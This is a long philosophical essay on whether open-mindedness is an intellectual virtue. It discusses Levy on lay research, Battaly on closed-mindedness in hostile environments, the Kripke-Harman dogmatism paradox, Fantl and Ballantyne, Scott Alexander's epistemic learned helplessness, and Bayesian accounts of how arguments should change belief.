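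The demon case refutes Kwong's claim that open-mindedness leads to truth without qualification, but it would also refute the same claim about eyesight. Sosa, as Madison notes, requires a virtue to work only in normal conditions, just as he wouldn't call a car unreliable because it won't start underwater. It is hard to say what counts as normal. For most people the important question is how well open-mindedness works in the conditions they live in, and neither Kwong nor Madison tries to measure that. Alsharif and Symons defend the idea that open-mindedness corrects confirmation bias, but even this makes its value depend on people having the bias.

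Madison doesn't think the motive test does much better. He describes two people who both hold their beliefs critically and give due weight to counterevidence, but only one of them is trying to believe what is true. It seems wrong to him to call open-mindedness a virtue in only one of them. He suggests that it may be a virtue simply because it makes someone a better thinker, given the kind of beings humans are, but he leaves that idea for another time.

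### Levy against doing one's own research

Neil Levy raises a more practical worry. In a 2006 article, he argued that people who gather arguments on controversial moral and political questions tend to end up with unjustified beliefs. His *Do your own research!* (2022) extends the argument to subjects that have experts. Levy notes that philosophers and conspiracy theorists both encourage ordinary people to investigate for themselves, and he thinks it is no accident that conspiracy theorists like this advice. He argues that lay research on expert topics tends to destroy knowledge, and that accepting what the experts say is a far more reliable way to reach the truth.

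A parent who reads a well-prepared opponent of vaccination, for example, will meet objections that she can't answer, though an immunologist easily could. She may come to believe something false. Even if she keeps her true belief, knowing of objections she can't answer may weaken her justification for it. *Epistemic Obligations of the Laity* makes the related suggestion that experts and laypeople have different duties in gathering evidence, and points out that each of us is an expert on very little.

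The best objection to Levy is that people first have to work out who the experts are. A man who believes everything his favourite broadcaster tells him about vaccines may think that he is following Levy's advice. Suppose that real experts are right 90% of the time on some question, that false experts are right 10% of the time, and that a layperson who reads both sides picks the right one 60% of the time. Deferring then beats reading only if she has at least a 63% chance of having chosen real experts. (These figures are invented, though psychologists have tried to measure how far open-minded thinking goes with accuracy.)

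Readers can identify experts on vaccines without much trouble, because medical qualifications and professional bodies are easy to find and the bodies mostly agree. Identifying experts on Carlsmith's question is much harder. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, but his premises also concern commercial incentives, military power and what people will do decades from now, and no profession studies all of that. A reader who wanted to defer would need to look at some of the arguments to decide whom to defer to.

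Levy still recommends that laypeople explore questions, but without trying to settle the truth of them. He thinks their research can improve their understanding even when it doesn't give them knowledge. This would suit someone who can read the case against vaccines and still have her child vaccinated, but not the young Scott Alexander, who believed every fringe historian he read.

### When a closed mind might be better

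Battaly, in *Can Closed-mindedness be an Intellectual Virtue?* (2018), examines the opposite trait, closed-mindedness. She describes closed-minded people as unwilling or unable to take relevant options seriously, and these options include questions, sources and methods as well as ideas and evidence. Her standard example is Paul, who thinks that people who commit crimes are irredeemable. He finds the idea of educating prisoners ridiculous and shuts down when it comes up in conversation. When he sees an article in favour of programmes to help people leaving prison, he scrolls past it.

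Paul is also dogmatic, because he refuses to consider alternatives to something he already believes. Battaly contrasts him with Pauline, who has no opinion yet. If Pauline ignores the evidence that such programmes work while making up her mind, she is closed-minded but not dogmatic. People can also be closed-minded through no fault of their own, if their surroundings give them no access to alternatives.

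Battaly calls a trait an "effects-vice" if most of what it does to people's knowledge is bad, whatever their motives. Paul's closed-mindedness lets him keep a false belief and stops him from learning whether prisoners can change. The trait can also make a false system of beliefs grow. Samuel Cartwright, a white nineteenth-century American doctor, believed that enslaved people lacked agency, so he attributed their escape attempts to a mental disorder he had made up. Closed-minded people harm others too, for example by refusing to believe reliable witnesses or by passing on falsehoods they haven't checked.

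Closed-mindedness may be a fault even when the belief it protects is true. Battaly imagines a pet owner who believes, but doesn't know, that her pet is well behaved, and who won't listen to complaints. Her belief is true, but ignoring the complaints may keep her from ever finding that out. This partly answers Carter and Gordon's point about physics, because a dogmatist who holds on to her true beliefs may give up knowledge and understanding by doing so.

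Battaly thinks there are exceptions. Researchers on the verge of a discovery may do well to ignore a relevant paper that has just come out and finish their own work. Her main exception concerns the trait of open-mindedness, not just single acts. She asks what someone who has knowledge should do if they wake up in an epistemically hostile environment, one full of falsehoods and unreliable sources. Her example is Oceania, the state in George Orwell's *1984*, where the Ministry of Truth rewrites the records and the Party teaches that ignorance is strength.

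In ordinary life, ignoring the claim that two and two make five isn't closed-minded, because the claim isn't a relevant option. Battaly assumes for the sake of argument that it becomes relevant in Orwell's Oceania simply because it is everywhere. A woman who refuses to engage with it there is therefore closed-minded, and Battaly thinks she is right to be. Almost every challenge she could listen to is false, so engaging would correct few of her errors and give the Ministry a good chance of talking her out of true beliefs. Refusing also saves her time for better questions.

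Battaly gives three reasons to doubt that a person owes it to her deluded neighbours to argue with them. She probably won't persuade them, taking the Party's claims seriously makes them look credible, and refuting them in public means repeating them. The last two reasons would count against nearly every public correction of a falsehood, so they need support from the first, and whether the first holds depends on the neighbours. In a note to the published paper, Battaly adds that a person who listens to her neighbours but is unwilling to revise her own beliefs is showing charity or civility rather than open-mindedness.

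Battaly's claim is narrower than her paper's title suggests. The woman should be closed-minded only about options that conflict with what she knows, and can be open-minded in her own projects and with reliable allies. Battaly advises caution in applying any of this to the present, which she thinks is still far from Oceania. But she says members of marginalised groups may already live in hostile environments.

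### Knowing that one is in Oceania

Battaly's advice is for people who have knowledge and whose surroundings are hostile. But Paul would say he is one of them. He thinks he knows that criminals never change, and that newspapers and universities are full of sentimental people who say they do. A loyal Party member who finds a dissident's pamphlet could reason the same way. Both would be misapplying the advice without being able to tell, and the people most likely to misapply it are the ones whose minds most need opening. In the dispute over AI, someone who thinks companies exaggerate the dangers to make their products sound powerful could decide that the environment is hostile and stop listening. So could someone who thinks the same companies play the dangers down to avoid regulation.

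Battaly could reply that she is describing what is best to do, not offering a test anyone can apply. Doctors can say a drug helps people with a certain disease even if some patients misdiagnose themselves. That is fair, but if the drug harmed everyone else, and most people with the symptoms didn't have the disease, patients would need a very good diagnosis before taking it.

A person can sometimes check whether a source is reliable without having to trust anyone else. In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Winston Smith hears that people have been demonstrating to thank Big Brother for raising the chocolate ration to twenty grams. He remembers hearing the day before that it was being cut to twenty grams, so he can tell that the announcements are unreliable. Someone who suspects a source of spreading misleading information can test it in the same way, on claims she can check for herself. Paul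 could look up how many people who complete the prison programmes are convicted again, but he would have to take seriously the evidence he has been scrolling past. So even someone who ends up justifiably closed-minded needs some open-mindedness to get there, and should probably repeat the check from time to time.

Battaly herself raises a further difficulty, which is that people may lose their knowledge in a hostile environment. If the woman could easily have been fooled about something, perhaps she doesn't know it, even though she is right. The advice to people with knowledge would then no longer apply to her. Battaly answers that a closed mind would still limit the damage.

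Khorasanee thinks these problems are a reason to define open-mindedness without assuming that it is good. On his account, a Democratic senator is closed-minded if she won't read a report favourable to Donald Trump because of her low opinion of him, and so is a student who screens out sources without credentials. Either may be justified, depending on how much time they have, how much they know about the subject and how likely they are to be misled. He tentatively suggests that open-mindedness suits benign circumstances, such as a well-run classroom, and closed-mindedness suits circumstances with malicious speakers and plenty of misinformation. Howard Curzer and Jessica Gottlieb, whose work he discusses, think that circumstances are now so bad that open-mindedness is a vice outside the classroom.

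This makes it easier for people to be honest. The senator can say that she has closed her mind on Trump and give her reasons, without pretending to have weighed the report. But it doesn't make the judgment easier, since someone who wrongly thinks her circumstances are malicious will close her mind when she should keep it open.

### Understanding and respect

If open-mindedness doesn't reliably lead to truth, it may still help people understand things. Taylor (2016), in *Open-Mindedness*, argues that most accounts wrongly assume open-minded people seek only knowledge of particular facts, when they also seek understanding. This fits Baehr's physics students, who were only trying to grasp general relativity. It also explains why a person might gain from an argument that doesn't change her beliefs. A supporter of prison programmes who talks to Paul may learn which of her reasons are weak and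 what he is afraid of.

However, she might come to understand two different things. One is the world, and Madison points out that nobody can understand something that is false, so this kind of understanding still depends on getting at the truth. The other is Paul's point of view, which she can understand even if he is wrong. But it isn't obvious that she needs to be willing to change her mind for that. Khorasanee imagines someone who learns general relativity well enough to explain it like a believer, while making sure that it has no effect on their own beliefs. He counts this person as closed-minded. If understanding other people's views is what makes open-mindedness valuable, a willingness to engage may be enough. A willingness to revise one's beliefs matters more to someone trying to find out what is true.

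In *The moral virtue of open-mindedness* (2018), Song argues that open-mindedness helps people flourish alongside others, independently of its role in correcting beliefs, and she distinguishes it from empathy and tolerance. According to Khorasanee, one of her examples is Daryl Davis, a Black musician who has spent years listening to members of the Ku Klux Klan. If Davis is admirable, it is because of how he treats people, not because the Klan might turn out to be right. Fantl disagrees with Song about the Klan and thinks that hearing such people out with an open mind can be a failure of solidarity with those they threaten. Davis is also an awkward example for Song because he presumably isn't willing to revise his belief in racial equality, and Battaly would call what he does charity or civility.

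### Teaching it to beginners

Much of the philosophical work on open-mindedness is meant to help teachers, and Tucker, in *Open-mindedness*, worries about what happens if they apply it. He calls changing one's mind in the wrong direction after giving a challenge a fair hearing "retrogressive revision". Spiegel had played down this risk, arguing that open-minded people will normally have other virtues, such as discernment, to protect them. Tucker points out that students are students partly because they haven't developed those virtues yet. They would also struggle to watch for their own biases, as Riggs and Kwong suggest, because this is difficult even for mature thinkers. If so, a student who hears the other side will tend to give up more truths for every error she corrects than her teacher would. Tucker admits that he doesn't know what evidence could test this, but he notes that schools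 have long discouraged teachers from preaching their own politics and religion, which would make sense if students were easy to sway.

Students also have more to lose than true beliefs. In an episode of *The Sopranos*, A.J. learns at school that Christopher Columbus was no hero, and his Italian-American father shouts that in their house Columbus is a hero. Someone who stops sharing the beliefs of their church or family may lose part of their place there, and Tucker doubts that a teenager is ready to weigh that loss against being right about Columbus.

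Tucker's remedy is to teach in stages, as a karate instructor gives beginners strict rules that black belts know when to break. Students should first learn to give opposing views a "mere hearing", which means listening calmly and politely without yet being willing to change their minds. If nobody in the class holds the opposing view, the teacher can play devil's advocate. But Tucker also reports an experiment by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001), in which groups that argued with a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting what they already believed. Groups facing a sincere dissenter had better ideas. Tucker hopes that warning students about this effect will be enough, though he gives no evidence that it would be. Without some protection against it, beginners could learn to listen politely to arguments without ever being moved by them, a habit Russell called "good form".

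## Refusing to be moved by an argument one cannot answer

A famous puzzle seems to show that anyone who knows something is entitled to listen politely to arguments against it without ever being moved by them, even though this looks like a bad habit. The philosopher Saul Kripke presented the puzzle in a 1972 lecture, and Gilbert Harman published a version of it the following year in his book *Thought*.

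### The dogmatism paradox

Ye (2015), in *Misleading Evidence and the Dogmatism Puzzle*, takes an example from Harman. A librarian knows that Tom stole a book, and reasons as follows:

1. I know that Tom stole the book.
2. Any evidence that he didn't steal it supports something false, and "misleading" just means supporting something false.
3. So I know that any such evidence is misleading.
4. I may ignore evidence that I know is misleading.
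5. So I may ignore any evidence I ever get that Tom is innocent.

Then Tom's mother, whom the librarian knows to be very reliable, says that his twin brother did it. By the reasoning above, the librarian can ignore her. That is plainly wrong, although each step looks harmless. Most philosophers who write about the paradox reject the conclusion first and then look for the mistake, as Fantl's student does with Zeno.

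Harman replies that new evidence can destroy knowledge. The librarian did know that Tom was the thief, but once a reliable witness has blamed the twin, her grounds are no longer good enough. She therefore no longer knows that the mother's word is misleading, and has no right to ignore it.

This explains why the librarian should listen once Tom's mother has spoken, but not why she shouldn't take precautions beforehand. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) points out that Kripke himself was concerned with a resolution made in advance. While the librarian still knows that Tom did it, she could resolve to ignore whatever his mother says. Beddor, in *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*, answers that it is irrational to intend to do something that one knows will be irrational when the time comes. That seems to rule out the resolution, but it is less clear that it rules out crossing the street whenever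 she sees Tom's mother, since she would then avoid hearing the evidence and wouldn't have to ignore it.

Salow (2024), in *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, gives an example that helps explain what is wrong with avoiding evidence. Someone picks up a suitcase, judges that it weighs about 15 kilograms, and reasonably believes that it weighs between 12 and 18. She could find out whether it weighs more than 17.5, but she thinks this can only do harm, because if it doesn't, she will go on believing that it weighs less than 18, and if it does, she will lose that true belief. Her mistake is to assume that the belief would still be true if the suitcase weighed more than 17.5 kilograms. In that case her estimate would be off by more than 2.5, and it could easily be off by 3, which would make the belief false. In the same way, if Tom's mother has something convincing to say, there is a good chance that the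 librarian has the wrong twin.

### Entitlement

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio found another gap in Harman's reply, according to Simpson's *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone* (2024). Some evidence is too weak to destroy knowledge. If a woman knows that a coin is fair and it lands heads three times running, she presumably still knows that it is fair. She can then infer that the three heads, which slightly favour a biased coin, are misleading. The principle in the fourth step, which Lasonen-Aarnio called Entitlement, is that people may ignore evidence they know to be misleading. She took "ignore" to mean ignore completely, so the woman needn't become even slightly less confident. That seems wrong, but Harman can't explain why, because the woman hasn't lost her knowledge. Lasonen-Aarnio concluded that people who accept Harman's reply must either reject Entitlement or tolerate some dogmatism. She found it hard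 to reject Entitlement, because taking account of evidence one knows to be misleading seemed to her like trusting a pathological liar.

Ye rejects Entitlement and thinks the comparison with a liar is mistaken. Learning that a man is a liar shows that his word is poor evidence, but we can know that evidence points to a falsehood without there being anything wrong with the evidence. In Ye's example, Philip is a champion swimmer who has gone for a swim, and his friend knows that he won't drown. The swim still makes drowning slightly more likely than if he had stayed at home, and if the tiles are slippery it makes sense to tell him to be careful. Similarly, someone who was 99.9% sure that the coin was fair, and thought the only alternative was a coin with two heads, should be about 99.2% sure after three heads.

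Becoming less confident of something you know may seem perverse, since you would knowingly be moving away from the truth. Ye compares it to refusing a bet that pays two dollars if you have hands and kills you if you don't. You know you have hands, so you know that accepting would leave you two dollars better off, but you would be foolish to accept if there were any chance you were wrong.

Ye allows that people can sometimes discount evidence because they know it is misleading. For example, a sports fan reads in a very reliable newspaper that one team won, and then in a less reliable one that the other team did. She still knows who won, so she infers that one of the second paper's few bad reporters probably wrote the story. She can then recover some of the confidence she lost, but not all of it, because she could be wrong about the reporter.

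Simpson keeps Entitlement and rejects the third step instead. He knows that his wife's birthday is 28 January. But if her mother told him it was really the 26th, confessed to having lied about it for years and produced a convincing forged birth certificate, he couldn't reasonably conclude that she was misleading him. He can already see this, so he doesn't know that all evidence against 28 January would be misleading. By contrast, someone who has studied the climate models and the other possible causes of warming can know that an oil executive's flimsy denial is misleading, and can give it no weight. On this view, a person who knows something still needs good enough grounds for dismissing each piece of evidence against it.

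### Fantl's three steps

*Knowledge And Dogmatism* (2013) goes further and argues that knowledge never gives anyone a licence to ignore evidence. Fantl disagrees. He accepts Entitlement and what he calls the "unpalatable dogmatist conclusion", though he claims only that it holds sometimes.

Fantl's argument starts from the claim that a person can know something even when she faces an argument against it that she can't fault. Hardly anyone denies this when the argument is a trick proof that 1 = 0, or when a conjuror seems to make a rabbit appear in an empty hat. Fantl extends the claim to vaccines, global warming, the existence of God and the Kennedy assassination. He thinks people often have enough support for their beliefs on these subjects for the beliefs to count as knowledge, and that their failure to find the flaw in an argument is rather weak evidence against those beliefs.

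The second step is that people who know a fact should do whatever that fact gives them a decisive reason to do. Someone who knows that a glass contains petrol, for example, shouldn't drink from it. The third step is that if an argument is misleading, that is normally a decisive reason not to become more confident of its conclusion. If a man says he is disregarding an argument because it is misleading, people may ask how he knows that, but nobody who agreed that it was misleading would ask why he was disregarding it.

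Together, the second and third steps amount to Entitlement, so Ye's objections apply to them. The bet about hands is a problem for the second step in particular, since it shows that knowing something doesn't always settle what to do. But these objections make little difference to Fantl's conclusion, because Ye is defending changes in confidence too small to make anyone lose their knowledge, and Fantl's closed-minded person refuses only to change her confidence significantly. Her confidence could drop from 99.9% to 99.2% and she would still be closed-minded in his sense.

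Fantl's case depends mostly on its first step. If an argument that seemed flawless always destroyed knowledge of controversial matters, the other two steps would never apply to such matters. He admits that these arguments sometimes destroy knowledge, so he needs to explain why they often don't.

### Why an amateur might be safer than an expert

Part of his explanation is that surprising evidence counts for more than unsurprising evidence. If someone in the audience can't see how a conjuror did a trick, that is no reason to believe in magic, because he would expect to be fooled. It would mean a little more if another conjuror couldn't see it either. Similarly, someone with no training in statistics would expect to miss the flaws in plenty of bad statistical arguments, so failing to find a flaw in one tells her almost nothing. A statistician who can't find a flaw learns more, because she would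 usually find one if it were there. So the amateur may keep her knowledge when an expert in the same position would lose it.

Fantl applies this to research on psychic phenomena. Some analyses that pool the results of many controlled studies appear to show that such phenomena exist, and most people can't judge the statistics. It seems obvious to them, though, that nobody can read minds. Fantl thinks that this feeling can give them knowledge, perhaps because it draws on a lifetime of experience. But the amateur's belief must rest on something she is able to judge. If she stopped believing in telepathy because of a different set of statistics, being bad at statistics won't protect her belief against these analyses.

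This gives authors an unusual reason to explain the other side's case properly. Readers who follow that case get better at judging arguments of that kind. If they still can't find a flaw in the author's own argument, they will have a harder time dismissing it as something they don't understand.

Ballantyne agrees that people can keep their knowledge in some of these cases, but disagrees about why. He imagines a layperson reading an article by industry-funded scientists who say that nobody has shown that smoking causes cancer. She can't find the flaw, but she still knows that it does, because she knows what the experts think and that the scientists may be biased. Her feeling that it is obvious doesn't help, because she hasn't seen a representative sample of the evidence on such a specialised subject, and so the feeling could only be right by luck.

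He also thinks an amateur should find her position uncomfortable when she reflects on it. She can see that an expert who found the article flawless would have to change her mind a little. The amateur doesn't have to, but only because she was "slacking off" and never became an expert, which seems a poor reason to stay confident.

Fantl replies that the amateur could instead reflect that the argument looks worrying because she doesn't really understand it, and that an expert could presumably say where it goes wrong. If she finds out that the experts are stuck too, that is further evidence, and she may no longer know. As for obviousness, people don't have to be moral philosophers to know that some acts are horribly wrong. They also have very strong support for many claims outside their expertise, such as that the Earth goes round the Sun and that chlorophyll makes plants green.

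Fantl seems right about slacking off. An expert who found no flaw in an argument would have to change her mind because she would normally have found one if it existed, and an amateur can't say that about herself. But the examples of the Sun and chlorophyll support Ballantyne more than Fantl, since nearly everyone who knows these things learned them, directly or indirectly, from scientists. The layperson's ignorance explains why the article on smoking shouldn't move her much, but not how she knows that smoking causes cancer. If she had got her views from a tobacco company, she would be just as ignorant and just as hard to move.

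### Wrongly thinking that one knows

Fantl's advice is for people who know that they are right, but people who only think they know will follow it too, and they may dismiss the argument that could have corrected them. Ballantyne adds that disputes over controversial subjects are often about whether anyone knows the answer. Even someone who does know may be unable to tell that she does. Battaly's advice about hostile environments had the same problem.

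Fantl accepts all this but says it doesn't make his principle false. A dish that contains no peanuts is safe for someone with a peanut allergy. That is true and worth knowing, even though a cook who is wrong about the peanuts could kill someone by relying on it.

This saves the principle, but the cook can read the ingredients, and a belief about vaccines or the existence of God has no such list. One of the main ways to find out whether such a belief amounts to knowledge is to test it against objections, which Fantl's principle allows people to skip. A sensible cook who wasn't sure about the peanuts would serve something else, and the equivalent for someone who isn't sure that she knows would be to hear the argument out.

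*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* describes Bernadette, a gravely ill woman who doesn't know that the cup in front of her contains medicine that would cure her. In one sense, she should drink it. Perhaps, in the same sense, a person who knows something should ignore the evidence against it. The paper defends a version of that conclusion for people who care only about keeping true beliefs and avoiding false ones. But Bernadette can't act on this kind of "should" until somebody tells her what is in the cup.

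Fantl says he isn't offering a complete guidebook, though he thinks people can sometimes tell that they know something without doing any philosophy. He is mainly answering a common complaint, "You can't answer my argument, so you should be less confident." He replies that the critic must also show that the other person doesn't know what she claims to know. This is a fair point about how to argue, but the man who can't answer the calculations about Oswald's rifle and is still sure there was a conspiracy can use it too. His critics would then have to go back to arguing about the assassination.

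Fantl takes the title of his book from a remark by Bertrand Russell, which he quotes at the start. Russell admitted that the open mind has "theoretical limitations", but thought it almost always wise to recommend it in practice because there is so little of it. Fantl's argument is compatible with Russell's view, because it shows that closed-mindedness can be right but gives people very little help in telling when it is.

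### Listening without being open to persuasion

Someone who isn't open to an argument might still want to talk to the person who makes it. Fantl thinks this is often a mistake too. If she admits at the start that nothing will change her mind, she will probably put the other person off, and if she hides it, she is manipulating him.

McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, is more hopeful. She imagines a good friend who has lost his job, spent months stuck at home on social media, and started to repeat the claims of QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of Satan-worshipping child abusers. She has no intention of believing any of it, but she can listen, try to understand what drew him to it, and hope that he becomes secure enough to reconsider. Since she never treats the theory as something that might be true, she would hardly count as open-minded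 even on an engagement account.

McCormick denies that this has to be deceptive. People worried about a friend's heroin use don't pretend that he might persuade them of its benefits. She also compares beliefs to emotions. Telling someone that a spider is harmless often doesn't reduce his fear, and a belief central to a person's identity may be just as hard to change with facts. She accepts that it would be wrong to use the friend merely as a means, which would happen if he couldn't share her purpose. But perhaps he could share it if it were described as helping him regain his autonomy.

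Fantl agrees that such conversations are possible but thinks they take charisma, which he says he lacks. The friend came because he thinks that *she* has been fooled, and he wants her to answer his points one by one, not counsel him. Fantl grants that people can keep some motives to themselves. A man who asks the way to a restaurant needn't explain that he only wants to see its old sign again. But Fantl compares McCormick's silence to that of an estate agent who doesn't mention that the sellers are avowed Nazis, which many buyers would reasonably want to know. The friend might just as reasonably not want to talk to someone who has no interest in learning from him.

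"Regaining autonomy" doesn't really answer this objection, because the friend would agree to it only if he didn't realise it meant giving up QAnon. The friendship gives McCormick a better answer. An old friend can probably guess what she thinks of QAnon without being told, so she isn't hiding much. Fantl's worry applies more to strangers, and he says that close friends may find these conversations easier.

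### Epistemic learned helplessness

Veber, who treats the dogmatism paradox as a problem about how to conduct inquiry, recommends a policy of "following the argument wherever it leads". Scott Alexander more or less followed this policy with ancient history when he was young. His essay on Slate Star Codex begins with a friend's complaint that people lack the basic skill of believing arguments, that is, of accepting the conclusion of a valid argument whether they like it or not. Alexander nodded at the time, but a few hours later he decided that this would be a terrible idea.

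He thinks he could out-argue the average uneducated person on most topics, until all they could say was that he must be wrong somehow. Specialists who have spent their lives refining their arguments could do the same to him, as Velikovsky and then his critics had done. The other fringe authors he read offered at least four rival explanations of Noah's flood, including a lost Ice Age civilisation and giant waves from a meteor strike. At most one could be right, so at least three false theories had seemed practically proven to him.

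He sided with the archaeology professors, which spared him the thirty years he thinks he would need to learn enough Near Eastern history to judge for himself. If anyone insists on giving him a new argument about the Early Bronze Age, he will say that it makes complete sense and then refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that it is right. He calls this epistemic learned helplessness, after the psychologists' term for giving up on escape when past attempts have failed. He also says probability theory requires this response if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones.

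Fantl's reason for dismissing an argument is that one knows its conclusion is false, while Alexander's is that false arguments can convince him, which he learned by reading authors who couldn't all be right. Alexander's reason is easier to check, because other people can try the same test on a subject without knowing the right answer first. His experience also counts against relying on what feels obvious, since Velikovsky's theory had once seemed to him "so obviously correct".

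But he goes too far in refusing to admit the slightest possibility. If he learns nothing from an argument, his confidence should stay the same, and presumably he wasn't completely certain of every detail of the Bronze Age before he heard it.

Alexander still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and refuses to be persuaded only when the arguments are notoriously deceptive and he knows little about the field. He recommends much more caution for other people. He thinks taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for 99% of people 99% of the time, and that it should be the last intellectual skill anyone learns. The people he knows who are best at it are also the smartest, perhaps because anyone else who tried it would soon be harmed by it.

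Even they make exceptions. Alexander mentions the argument that we are probably living in a computer simulation, and the doomsday argument, which infers from our place in the order of human births that humanity may not last much longer. His third example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises such an enormous reward for a small payment that even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth the money. He has never heard a coherent argument against any of these, or met anyone who fully accepts them and lives accordingly. The closest case he knows is a friend's story about a man who became a religious fundamentalist because of Pascal's Wager.

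He is much less admiring of some other people who follow arguments. He recalls a study that found terrorists were disproportionately well off and college educated, and that many were engineers. One explanation he has heard is that engineering teaches people to see things in black and white. He adds that clever engineers may never have met an argument they couldn't judge, so when someone gives them a good argument for terrorism, they act on it. This is speculation, and it doesn't explain why almost no engineers become terrorists.

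Alexander puts responsible doctors at the other extreme. They won't trust a new finding, however plausible, until it has been through a long series of studies, and they have institutions to sift the results and tell them what to conclude. This seems better than his own policy of nodding and taking no notice, because doctors can eventually accept a new idea that is true. If the standard history of the Bronze Age were wrong, Alexander would go on believing it until the professors noticed the error.

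He recognises that this helplessness has a drawback. People who never develop it are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but he thinks they are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong and get everyone else to consider it. He is glad that they exist and that most people aren't like them. He mentions that in some circles the claim that astrology *doesn't* work sounds weird. Someone who grew up there and refused to be argued into weird beliefs would go on believing in astrology.

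## What probability theory says an argument should do to a belief

Alexander defends his refusal to change his mind about the Bronze Age with a claim about probability. He writes on Slate Star Codex that if he knows a false argument sounds just as convincing as a true one, then an argument's convincingness "provides no evidence either way". This claim can be checked with Bayes' rule.

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A credence of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and an observation changes the odds like this:

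new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. If an observation is three times as probable when the claim is true, it triples the odds.

### Meeting an argument one can't fault

Meeting an argument for a claim and finding no flaw in it is an observation like any other. Suppose a woman has a credence of 1% in each of 10,000 claims, and that 1% is about right, so 100 of them are true. She meets an argument she can't fault for 30 of the 100 true claims. How much such an argument should raise her credence depends on how often she also meets one for a false claim.

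| False claims for which she meets such an argument | Likelihood ratio | Her credence after meeting one |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (2,970 claims) | 1 | 1% |
| 20% (1,980 claims) | 1.5 | about 1.5% |
| 3% (297 claims) | 10 | about 9% |

In the last row, 30 of the 327 such arguments she meets are for true claims, or about 9%. To reach 50% from a single argument, she would need a likelihood ratio of 99.

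So Alexander is right if his condition holds. His experience with the fringe historians suggests that it nearly does, since several false theories convinced him as thoroughly as the rebuttals did. He can hardly know that his ratio is exactly 1, but the second row shows that if it is really 1.5, ignoring one argument will put his credence off by only half a percentage point.

Small likelihood ratios can combine into a large one. Ten independent arguments with a ratio of 1.5 each would multiply the odds by about 58 and take the woman from 1% to about 37%. Ten chapters by one gifted author aren't independent, because the same gift makes all of them convincing. Alexander's policy would serve him worst on a subject where many unconnected people had found different reasons for the same conclusion. The policy also applies only to how convincing an argument feels. If the author cites an inscription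 and Alexander confirms that its text matches the author's claim, he has made a separate observation with its own likelihood ratio.

The same arithmetic supports Fantl's view that an amateur may keep a belief when an expert in the same position couldn't. Suppose that in some field 60% of the arguments for true claims are sound, while the rest, and all the arguments for false claims, contain a flaw. An amateur who misses nine flaws in ten will find nothing wrong with 96% of the arguments for true claims and 90% of those for false ones, which gives a ratio of about 1.07. For an expert who misses one flaw in ten, the figures are 64% and 10%, and the ratio is 6.4. If both start at 1%, the amateur should end up at about 1.1% and the expert at about 6%. (These numbers are invented, and the real ones must vary a great deal from field to field.)

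### Arguments chosen to persuade

People hear many arguments because somebody wants to convince them. Alexander thinks that politicians, dishonest businessmen and smooth-talking romantic partners could talk the average uneducated person into anything. In such a case, the listener observes that someone who wanted to convince her found something convincing to say, which might well have happened even if the claim were false.

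Suppose ten facts bear on a claim to which a woman gives a credence of 1%. Each fact, independently of the others, has a 60% chance of favouring the claim if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false. If she looks up three of the facts at random and all three favour the claim, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, and her credence should rise to 3.3%. Suppose instead that an advocate goes through all ten and shows her three that favour the claim. He could have found at least three 99% of the time if the claim were true, but also 83% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.2, and her credence should rise to about 1.2%, even though she may have learned the same three facts.

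If she knows that the advocate would have shown her every favourable fact he had, she should become less confident, even though she has heard three true things in favour of the claim and nothing against it. The other seven facts must have gone against him, which makes the ratio about 0.2 and lowers her credence to 0.2%, about a fifth of what it was before he spoke. So when a skilled and well-prepared advocate offers little evidence for a claim, that is evidence against it.

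An advocate's motives don't make all his arguments worthless. A mathematician may badly want people to accept her theorem, but if she gives them a proof they can reliably check line by line, they can ignore her motives, because she could hardly have produced it if the theorem were false. When listeners can't check an argument, it helps to hear an equally able advocate for the other side, who will want to bring up the seven facts the first one left out.

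Arguments can also become selected without anyone trying to mislead. People who think that AI might kill everyone have an obvious reason to write long reports about it, while people who think it will probably be fine tend to write about something else. A reader who meets many careful arguments for worry and few careful replies should allow for this. (The companies that sell AI have the opposite incentive, so she should allow for that too.)

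### Old evidence

These calculations treat an argument as an event that happens to the listener and ignore its content. One reason is that the standard theory has trouble with that content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics often object that the theory requires logical omniscience, meaning a credence of 1 in every logical truth and 0 in every logical falsehood. A person who met that requirement would already have seen everything that followed from her beliefs, so an argument could change her beliefs only if it contained a new fact.

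Real people are more like the concertgoer who hadn't connected the last train with the end of the concert. Fleisher (2021), in *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, asks for a country whose name contains three u's. Many people can't think of one, but immediately agree that Uruguay does when asked. Fleisher explains this by proposing that minds are fragmented, so a person can use a piece of information for one task and fail to find it for another.

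The best-known form of the difficulty is the problem of old evidence, which the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980. By 1915, astronomers had known for at least fifty years that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves at a rate that Newton's theory didn't predict. Einstein then worked out that his new theory of general relativity entailed the correct rate. He became more confident in the theory, and he was surely right to. But he already knew about Mercury, so his credence in the fact was 1 whether he supposed his theory was true or false, which makes the likelihood ratio 1. Applied strictly, the rule implies that Mercury's orbit shouldn't have affected his confidence at all.

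Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that Einstein's discovery was that general relativity *entails* the known orbit. Einstein hadn't been certain of this before he did the calculation, so learning it could raise his credence in the theory. This account fits arguments in general, because someone who follows an argument learns that its premises support its conclusion. But it lets people be unsure of a logical truth while holding them to rules that seem to require certainty about it, and Bas van Fraassen argued that this uncertainty can't be combined with those rules.

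*The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) denies that there is a problem. In one of its examples, John has won a lottery, and the theory being assessed is that the draw was fair. Even if we are certain that John won, a fair draw would have given him only a tiny chance of winning, and the calculation should use that chance. Fleisher reaches a similar result differently. He proposes that people judge a theory from a fragment of their mind that leaves out the known fact, and he thinks that even an ideally rational person would do well to set information aside this way.

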